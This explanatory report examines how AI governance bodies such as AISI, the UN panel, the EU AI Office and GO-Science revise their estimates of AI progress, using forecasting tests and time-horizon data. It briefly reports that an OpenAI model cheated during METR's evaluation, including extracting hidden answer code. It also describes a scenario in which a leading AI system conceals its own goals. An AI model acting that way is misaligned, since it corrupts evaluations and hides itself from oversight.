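
Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance that some AI model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. It later raises this to 35% and then 50%, and finally a model passes, which makes it 100%. The panel's movement is

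0.05² + 0.15² + 0.50² = 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.25 = 0.275

The panel's initial uncertainty was 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so it moved about 30% more than one would expect on average. This does not show that the panel overreacted, because even a perfect reasoner can move more or less than the average in a particular case. For example, someone watching two fair coin tosses should start with a 25% probability that both will be heads. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If the first is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, and movement is 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, although neither case produces exactly that amount.

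A single path of beliefs can occasionally be suspicious because it moves too much. If a forecaster starts at 50%, total movement should exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. There is no equivalent limit for too little movement. Consider a panel that gives a 50% chance that someone will steal a leading AI model within a year. If no theft occurs, the panel should lower the probability slightly every day, and its total movement will be less than 0.001 even though it has updated correctly.

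One therefore has to average over many questions to tell whether a body moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that 200 independent questions, all starting at 50%, should produce a total movement of 50, and that the total should lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. These limits are deliberately cautious, and with 20 questions there is no lower limit. For practical use, they recommend a more sensitive test based on averages, as long as the total movement in the data is at least 3. That corresponds to about a dozen questions starting at 50%, which would reveal only large errors.

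Averages can also miss problems, as this example shows. A panel correctly starts at 50%, receives one signal that is right 75% of the time, and later learns the answer. The table shows the panel's average movement over the life of the question and the average Brier score of its forecast after the signal. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

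| Panel's belief after a favourable signal | Average movement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, as the signal warrants | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 60%, an underreaction | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 90%, an overreaction | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 50%, because the panel ignored the signal | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The initial uncertainty is 0.25, so the movement test picks out the panels that misread the signal. But it passes the panel that ignored the signal, because learning nothing until the answer arrives is consistent with the little that panel knew. The Brier score detects that panel, but it gives the same value for underreaction and overreaction. A researcher who wants to detect slowness needs both measures, and preferably also the forecasts of someone who followed the news closely. If attentive forecasters reached 56% in March and the panel reached it in September, the panel was about six months late.

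The requirement that the panel start from the correct probability matters just as much. A sceptical committee might give each AI milestone in a series a 10% chance, and then half of them happen. If it changes its forecasts only when the outcomes are known, its average movement is 0.41 against an initial uncertainty of 0.09. The committee's initial forecasts were too low, but the test makes it look as if it greatly overreacts. If it keeps giving each new milestone a 10% chance, it is failing to learn from its record.

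Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasters moved about 20% too much on average. Edwards's experiments with bags of chips would lead one to expect too little movement, so this result is a reason not to assume that a body is underreacting before looking at its forecasts. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, so the measure seems to capture a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

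### The records these tests need

Both tests require a body to answer the same question repeatedly, date each answer, and ask about things whose outcomes become known. The question's wording also has to stay the same. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of framing a question can shift experts' dates for the same AI milestone by ten to 15 years. A reworded survey could produce a shift as large as the 13-year change in the median date for machines outperforming people at every task, even if nobody had changed their mind. It may also be decades before anyone can score a survey forecast for 2047.

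Economic forecasting has the necessary records. One of the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used has run since 1968 and covers the same variables every quarter. They included only forecasters with at least ten observations. A panel that forecast quarterly could supply ten in two and a half years, but one that forecast only in an annual report would need a decade.

Such records are scarce for AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how well calibrated forecasters are. The UN panel published its first report in July 2026, so there is no earlier edition against which to measure a revision. Readers can compare successive editions of the International AI Safety Report to see when a finding first appears, but neither test works without numbers. METR keeps a dated log of new measurements and corrections, which helps establish when evidence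 became available but doesn't record what any government body believed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a research project that repeatedly asks experts for probabilities, comes closer to what the tests require.

A published position is also an imperfect record of belief. Members may revise their views every month while the official text stays the same for a year and then changes sharply. In that case, a test based only on the text would partly measure the publication schedule.

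### Noise and corrections in AI measurements

In economics the outcome is usually a published statistic, but in AI it may be an uncertain measurement, so a body that treats each new figure as exact can overreact.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its curve-fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. According to a later analysis by METR (2026), the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. A committee that cited METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and again in March would have revised its estimate downward even though the model had not changed. Counting the February figure as a misjudgment would be unfair, since it was the best one available.

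Economists have the same problem because governments revise their statistics. Bordalo and colleagues scored forecasts mainly against the first published figures, which match what forecasters could know at the time, and then checked whether later revisions changed the results. Someone testing an AI governance body could do the same, but would have to specify beforehand which version of a measurement to score forecasts against.

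The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. According to METR, the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter, because the model had done especially well on some of the public ones.

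Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but it had measured human working times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. A main author of the original paper wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

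Equal multiples in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all roughly equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A body that treats every tenfold increase as equal progress will sometimes overreact and sometimes underreact.

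The most extreme example of noise is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
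| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a committee believes that the best models have a horizon of about 12 hours. If it adopts whichever of these numbers it happens to see, it may lower its estimate slightly, raise it about sixfold or raise it more than twentyfold, all from the same test runs. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

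METR's reasoning follows the general rule for combining an existing estimate with a noisy measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (measurement − old estimate)

w = V(old) / [V(old) + V(measurement)]

V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, and it makes sense to measure changes in time horizons in doublings. If the committee believes the horizon is 12 hours and a new measurement gives 48 hours, the difference is two doublings. If both numbers are equally uncertain, w is one half, and the committee should move one doubling, to 24 hours. If the measurement has three times the variance of the old estimate, w is one quarter, and the committee should move half a doubling, to about 17 hours. A committee that always adopts the latest figure will tend to have to reverse part of the change later. When the old estimate and the new measurement are equally uncertain, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's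 regression would give such a committee a slope of −0.5.

Slowness can also be hard to detect if a body overreacts to weak signals and underreacts to strong ones, like the participants that Augenblick and colleagues studied, because the two errors could cancel out in the average. One would have to test the body's responses to weak and strong evidence separately to notice.

Yes-or-no questions have these problems too. Suppose a panel had forecast whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have a time horizon above 24 hours. The answer would have been "no" under METR's standard method and "yes" under either alternative method. If the panel had forgotten to specify a method, it could look well informed or badly out of date depending on which one was used to score its forecast.

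### Is a large revision a sign of an earlier mistake?

People sometimes infer from the size of a revision that a body has been revising its beliefs too slowly. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 prompted one such argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own index of test scores, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major update in response had probably misjudged the situation before. The post says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

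A single large revision does not prove that a body has been revising its beliefs too slowly. Someone who correctly gives an event a 5% chance will have to revise that to 100% one time in 20. METR's new estimate also rested partly on evidence that outsiders could not have seen. According to Infobae, it was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A regulator who still cited 1.7 the day before the report came out was therefore up to date.

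The blogger's better argument is that people at the AI companies had already said publicly that progress was speeding up. If forecasters heard those statements and gave them no weight, they may well have underreacted. But the companies had an interest in being believed, so some discount was reasonable. To show that the discount was too large, one would need to know how often such claims had turned out to be true and whether the same forecasters had been surprised in the same direction before.

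## How do standing bodies schedule and trigger revisions?

A governance body can decide in advance when to revise its beliefs, either by publishing on fixed dates or by naming events that require a review. Fixed dates are simple and hard to evade, but important news may come months before the next one. Triggers can work faster if someone watches for the event and has to act when it happens.

### Reports on fixed dates

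By October 2025 the International AI Safety Report team had decided that one report a year was not enough. As Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, and the 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. They also thought that people got used to new capabilities so quickly that they struggled to keep an accurate sense of the pace.

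Two shorter Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report came out before its second edition. The first, dated 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, dated 25 November (the department's *Second key update*, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. In a press release carried by AAP (*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*), Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates". The second edition followed in February 2026. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a Key Update to that edition.

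Some of the delay in these reports comes from careful checking. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A fuller draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Planning had started in February 2025, a year before publication.

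The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also follows an annual schedule. Its first report came out days before a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The next is due before the May 2027 meeting and should be more comprehensive, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. The panel's report page gives no dates for its planned thematic briefs.

Laws are reviewed less often. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. A full evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, an interval in which a quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 100-fold.

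The Act also allows some changes between reviews. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which subjects it to the strictest duties, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can amend this threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then normally have three months to object. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

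A threshold based on computing power can go out of date even when estimates of that power are accurate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that most of the gains they described in 2025 came without larger training runs. A model could therefore become much more capable and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, but only after someone notices it.

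### The age of the public picture

If a body publishes a report every T months, and the evidence in each report is D months old at publication, readers are relying on evidence that is D + T months old just before the next report. For an annual report whose evidence is three months old at publication, the evidence ages from three months to 15.

The table shows the worst case, just before a new report appears. It uses the earlier formula for an outdated level, 2^(age/d), where d is the doubling time.

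| Months between reports (T) | Age of evidence at publication (D) | Greatest age | Growth missed if d = 4 months | Growth missed if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 13-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

Publishing more often helps a great deal at first and then less, because the evidence takes three months to get into print on any schedule. With a four-month doubling time, the estimates in even a new report are too low by a factor of 1.7.

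The benefit of an interim update also depends on its timing. If the evidence in the International AI Safety Report is typically three months old at publication, the evidence in the January 2025 edition would have been about 15 months old by the next edition without an update. The October update came almost nine months into the cycle, when that evidence was about 12 months old. At a four-month doubling time, the update reduced the worst error from 13-fold to eightfold. An update halfway through the year would have reduced it to less than fivefold. The November update could not reduce this error because it was about safeguards.

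Some readers also receive the findings late. In September 2026, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation of the second edition at Daystar University in Kenya. The article reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, a figure published in February.

Readers can reduce the error if a report also gives a rate of growth. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The task length had more than tripled in a year, so its doubling time was at most about seven and a half months. A reader in December 2026, ten months after publication, could assume the same rate, multiply the half hour by 2.5, and guess that the figure had reached at least an hour and a quarter.

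This works only as well as the rate. If readers assume one doubling time and the true one is different, their updated figure is wrong by a factor of

2^(A/d_true − A/d_assumed)

where A is the age of the evidence. Suppose the evidence is 15 months old and readers assume seven months when the truth is four. The exponent is 3.75 − 2.14 = 1.61, so their figure is about three times too low. That is a large error, but readers who had used the old level unchanged would have been 13 times too low.

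Readers can also adjust too much. If they assume a doubling time of four months and the true one is seven, their figure is three times too high, which is only slightly better than the 4.4-fold error from not adjusting. Adjusting helps as long as the assumed doubling time is more than half the true one. If progress has stopped, any adjustment makes the figure worse. A body that publishes a rate should therefore also say when it last checked that the rate still held.

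The UN panel, whose evidence ran to May 2026, gave a range of four to seven months for the doubling time of software task length. By May 2027, the tasks will be 3.3 times as long if seven months is right and eight times as long if four is right. Even a reader who extrapolates correctly from the May 2026 level will be left with a range whose top is more than double its bottom.

### How the UK AI Security Institute revised its estimate

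The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the clearest account so far of a government body changing its view of an AI trend, in this case hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, stated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* applied this figure to the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction.

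AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. The institute gives AI models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a security weakness, and it assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

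Each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on a task. AISI knows that results under this limit understate what the models can do, but it keeps the limit to compare old and new models.

In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of eight months for task length. In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, so a department that used the November figure to plan its cyber defences a year ahead would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February figure.

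AISI checked whether a single model was responsible for the new figure. When any one model was left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks, a related but broader skill, gave 4.2 months. These checks make the February estimate more credible, but they don't fully explain the revision. AISI gives a starting date for the February trend but not for the November one, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from new models and how much from the choice of period.

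Then AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. It reported the results in May but did not announce a third doubling time, because it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests had also become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

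AISI responded sensibly to noisy evidence by reporting the surprise at once but keeping its number until it had better tests. But all the new evidence pointed in the same direction. One revision followed by one surprise is far too little data for Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test of underreaction, and AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction. Even so, a body with this record should ask whether it is adjusting too little.

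The May results also show a weakness in schedules tied to product releases. AISI had already published results for Mythos Preview when it received a newer version of the same model. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A regulator that revisited its assumptions only when a company announced a new model could have missed this improvement.

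The faster rate reached businesses in a simpler form. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at the security company Huntress said that AISI now assessed AI's offensive cyber capabilities as doubling every four months, twice the earlier pace. The direction was right, but the statement omitted the 80% success rate, the token limit and the narrow range of tasks, all of which are needed to check a later figure against this one.

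AISI revised its estimate because it kept running the same tests and the results changed. The revision was not prompted by a deadline, and AISI mentions no threshold set in advance. Most governance bodies can't run their own tests because they have no laboratory. They depend on other people's measurements and have to decide which of those will make them reconsider.

### Recorded assumptions and signposts

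The best-known method for making that decision is Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. Planners first list the assumptions a plan rests on. They then pick out those that could fail within the plan's time frame and would force them to change the plan if they did. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show the assumption beginning to fail.

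The planners also prepare shaping actions, to try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, in case it fails. A labour ministry's committee might assume that no AI system will handle a full day of benefit claims unaided before 2030. A signpost might be a system that processes a week of realistic claims with no more errors than clerks make. Requiring a human to sign every refusal would be a shaping action, because it would keep some of the work with clerks. Reserving money for retraining in 2028 would be a hedging action.

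A committee that writes its assumption down should be less likely to keep it without reconsidering it. If it never states what it believes about clerical work, each new result can seem compatible with its plan. A dated statement gives members something to disagree with and gives outsiders a record of what the committee believed. Most AI governance bodies have no such record. Even with a written assumption, members may not accept that a signpost has appeared.

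Sarma and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in their RAND study. They want governments to set explicit triggers for reassessment. They say governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if, for example, AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. They also argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend that governments track several indicators in real time.

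In a later chapter of the same study, Sarma and colleagues are more cautious, warning against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They explain that people find it hard to set thresholds in advance, dispute what a result means when it arrives, and need to fit their response to circumstances they could not foresee. Language models drafted most of the study under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it, so its recommendations need to be judged on their arguments.

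The two chapters are compatible if a trigger requires a government only to reconsider an assumption. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk thresholds, often set in terms of test results, that require a specific action such as adding a safeguard. A false alarm from one of these thresholds costs a company money and may delay a product, while one from a reassessment trigger takes up only a few committee meetings, so the committee can make that trigger more sensitive.

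### One trigger, step by step

A body would have to define Sarma and colleagues' first example, the software project of several weeks, more precisely before using it as a trigger. It might define "several weeks" as a 50% time horizon of 80 hours (two working weeks). It must also specify which tasks count and how to treat cheating. Of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, only the one that counted attempts to cheat as successes would have set off this trigger.

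Next, someone has to monitor the trigger. In mid-2026 this would have been difficult, because neither METR nor AISI had enough long tasks. Models could have passed 80 hours without anyone being able to tell. METR's addition of much longer tasks in November should help, but a body also needs a second trigger for when the first can't be measured. It could agree to reopen the assumption whenever a model completes all the longest tasks in a test. AISI's results for Mythos Preview would have met that condition.

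The body then has to decide how sure it needs to be that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. If the body waits until the bottom of the interval is above 80 hours, the central estimate will be about 160 hours. That extra doubling delays the revision by four to seven months at the doubling times the UN panel cited. Acting on the central estimate is quicker but will sometimes be premature.

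The threshold should also allow for the time reassessment takes. If a panel needs four months to agree on a new position and time horizons double every four months, a review triggered at 80 hours will end when the best models have reached 160. To finish by the time models reach 80 hours, the panel has to start at 40. Panels that decide by broad consensus will usually need to start earlier than those that vote.

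Finally, the body must be required to respond. It might give a named official two weeks to circulate the result and members 90 days to publish a decision. Members could keep the assumption, but they would have to explain why. To stop them from ignoring the deadline, the rules could make an assumption lapse unless it is renewed by then.

A body also needs triggers for slower-than-expected progress. If it expects time horizons to double every seven months and the longest measured horizon has not increased for a year, it should revisit that expectation. Without such a trigger, its procedures would detect only underestimates of progress.

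A trigger with a short deadline can save a lot of time. When news arrives at a random point in an annual cycle, the next report is six months away on average, and getting the evidence into print adds three months. If a body instead measures a new model within one month and reassesses within another three, the total is four months rather than nine. These numbers are illustrative, and the saving would disappear if the measurement took half a year or if members spent that long arguing about whether the trigger had fired.

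### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

Under EU law, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

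*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members of the panel begin preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, but issuing it requires a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The expert leading a task can ask the European Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the members support the request, though the AI Office may refuse. A minority can therefore start collecting evidence before most of the panel is convinced.

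After an alert, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties. But the alert does not oblige the Commission to take any of these steps. The panel also judges each case itself, and no list of results requires it to meet and vote. The procedure therefore lacks a threshold fixed in advance and an obligation to respond, which are two parts of a complete trigger.

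Alerts concern particular models, so they are more a way to act on a risk than to revise beliefs about a trend. The 10^25 threshold is closer to a complete trigger, because a company whose model reaches it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and the stricter duties normally follow. This procedure can also start without anyone at the AI Office changing their mind about how fast AI is advancing.

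The panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until August 2026, when its own investigative powers would begin. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members on 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those 12 months. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

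The AI Office used its new powers soon after it received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. No public information connects these requests to an alert, and no qualified alert was publicly known by December 2026. One may still exist, because the panel need not publish opinions that would reveal business secrets.

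### Legal certainty and hype

Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan products years ahead, because they need to know which duties will apply to them. When the AI Office began enforcing the Act's transparency rules, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called the Act "durable" and said it gave innovators "legal certainty", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A threshold that moved after every new test result would provide neither durability nor legal certainty. Each change in the rules would also bring new compliance costs, which Sarma and colleagues say tend to favour large companies over startups.

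A body that reopens its position after each impressive demonstration also risks reacting to hype, because it will often be responding to weak evidence, which people already tend to overrate. Companies that wanted more or less regulation could time their announcements to exploit this habit. A government that kept reversing itself would find it harder to persuade anyone when the evidence was strong.

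These are good arguments against changing rules every few months, but much weaker ones against revising beliefs. In three months, AISI cut its estimate of the cyber doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and no company's legal duties changed as a result. Its readers could strengthen their defences, wait for more data or do nothing. Revising beliefs separately from rules also makes the rules easier to defend, because a regulator that has tracked a trend for two years can show that a change in the law does not rest on a single result.

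Official estimates affect investment and security spending even when no law changes, so a careless revision can do harm. Another risk is that a body revises its beliefs every month but never updates its rules. To prevent this, a regulator could set a stricter trigger for revising its rules than for revising its beliefs. One measurement might oblige it to reconsider its estimate, while a proposal to amend a threshold would require two independent measurements. If each has a 10% chance of being a false alarm, the chance that both are is 1%, but getting the second measurement takes time.

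The law can change even when formal reviews are infrequent. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Verdict reports new dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Companies that had prepared for the original date had to change their plans long before the Act's first full evaluation.

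### Has a trigger changed a body's position?

No standing governance body has publicly shown that a trigger it set in advance led it to change its view of an AI capability trend. AISI changed its view without such a trigger. The International AI Safety Report published an update because progress had been fast, but it had not specified beforehand how fast progress would have to be to prompt one. Sarma and colleagues' triggers are only proposals.

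The best evidence that triggers can work comes from AI companies. Several have written frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list three companies that added protections to new models in 2025 because of the risk of biological or chemical weapons: Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

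In these cases, companies wrote down a threshold, tested for it and acted on the result within a single product release. But each company set its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the outcome, while a public panel would have less information and more members who must agree. The companies also changed how they released a model, which doesn't show that they changed their view of how fast AI was improving. To show such a change, a governance body would have to publish its assumption and threshold before the event and its decision afterwards, all dated.

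## How are scenario exercises on AI run and repeated?

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives the government scientific advice, has written two sets of AI scenarios for officials to test their plans against. It developed the first in 2023 and published a replacement in June 2026. Both sets describe 2030, so comparing them shows how the office's view of AI's future changed in less than three years.

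### How GO-Science built the 2023 set

GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios quickly for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, with input from more than 70 experts in universities, industry and government. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the method combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, a way of checking which combinations of uncertain factors make sense together.

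The team first listed 27 factors that were important and uncertain. It then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty. At the low end of capability, AI improved gradually and only responded to requests, with a human overseeing it. At the high end, an early form of AGI set its own goals and improved itself. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2^5 = 32 possible scenarios.

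To shorten this list, the team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed incoherent. For example, if experts decided that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI, that would remove eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2^3 = 8 ways. This process left 13 scenarios, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The team then wrote a story about each, scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and added questions for policymakers.

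The vote was meant to select a diverse and interesting set of futures, not the most likely ones. AI reaches the highest capability score in two of the five scenarios, but this doesn't mean the experts gave that outcome a 40% chance. GO-Science also left out new UK policies so that officials could test their own, and deliberately excluded largely favourable futures.

The office then had Thinks, a research company, discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public. Participants ranked the importance of safety, capability and other factors before seeing the scenarios and reconsidered their ranking afterwards. They also discussed how plausible each scenario was, but GO-Science reported no probabilities from them or from the experts.

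The full report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025. It appears as an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had issued for the summit. A shorter GO-Science paper from October 2023 had already considered a range of scenarios for 2030. Each scenario in the full report included turning points set in 2025, and almost a third of that year had passed by the time the report was published.

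### The 2026 revision

GO-Science produced the new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with AISI and DSIT. Officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops, and outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge. The new set keeps the basic method and most of the uncertainties from the 2023 set, but the team completely rewrote the evidence behind the uncertainties. They also added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because the 2023 set had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to employment.

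The five new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability, which GO-Science calls trajectories. Progress slows in the first, continues in the second and accelerates sharply in the third.

| Capability by 2030 | 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Organisations limit what AI may do, and few people lose their jobs |
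| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Models that anyone can download come close to the best, and misuse spreads |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | None | AI mainly helps workers, and allies agree on safety standards |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI replaces many office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
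| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Countries race each other, and the leading system conceals its own goals |

Six uncertainties with two extremes each would allow 64 combinations. GO-Science describes the elimination of combinations and the vote only for the 2023 set. In 2026 it updated the scales and wrote new stories, four of which closely resemble stories in the old set. Starting from the old set saves a great deal of work, but it may also anchor the new stories to old assumptions. Comparing what the two sets assume about capability is one way to check for this.

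### What GO-Science changed about capability

The scenario descriptions are more useful than the scores for this comparison, because GO-Science defines the scores relative to the AI of the time. The scenario with widely available models scored 3 for capability in 2023 and 1 in 2026, although the AI systems in the 2026 version can do far more.

| Assumption about 2030 | 2023 set | 2026 set | Change |
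|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, slowest scenario | AI struggles with tasks that have several steps | In fields such as software, AI completes tasks that take an expert days | Raised |
| Oversight, slowest scenario | AI usually needs close human oversight | AI needs occasional human intervention | Raised |
| Widely available models | Moderate progress, especially in generating text, voices and video | AI outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity | Raised |
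| Scenario with large job losses | Narrow systems do particular tasks very well | AI can do most of the work of a remote employee | Raised |
| Robots in that scenario | A breakthrough in robotics disrupts many jobs | Robots do some real-world tasks but are not widespread outside industry | Lowered |
| Most capable system | A system sold as AGI can work on a task for days or weeks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any period | Raised |
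| Arrival of that system | As 2030 approaches | From 2029 | Kept |

In its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science raised almost all of its earlier assumptions about work done on a computer and became more cautious only about robots. It barely changed the date of the most capable system, but assumed that system would be more powerful.

In 2023, GO-Science treated superintelligence as a "wildcard" that was possible but unlikely by 2030. In that wildcard, an AI system repeatedly improved itself until it surpassed all humans at every task. The main set of scenarios now also includes a similar one, Take-Off, in which AI systems automate AI research and set off rapid rounds of self-improvement but still fall slightly short of that level.

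The capability assumptions in the AI Disappoints scenario are out of date. In the scenario, AI in 2030 struggles with complex reasoning, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use even partly autonomous agents. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing systems that already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields. In the scenario, investors also abandon AI in 2025, causing a brief financial crisis. Outside funding for AI companies actually grew by more than 200% that year.

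GO-Science kept the crash but postponed it. In Slow Burn, the market correction comes in 2028 and progress slows afterwards. Some postponement was unavoidable, since a scenario written in 2026 can't include a crash in 2025. But if each new edition delays the slowdown by another three years, readers should ask what evidence would persuade GO-Science to drop it.

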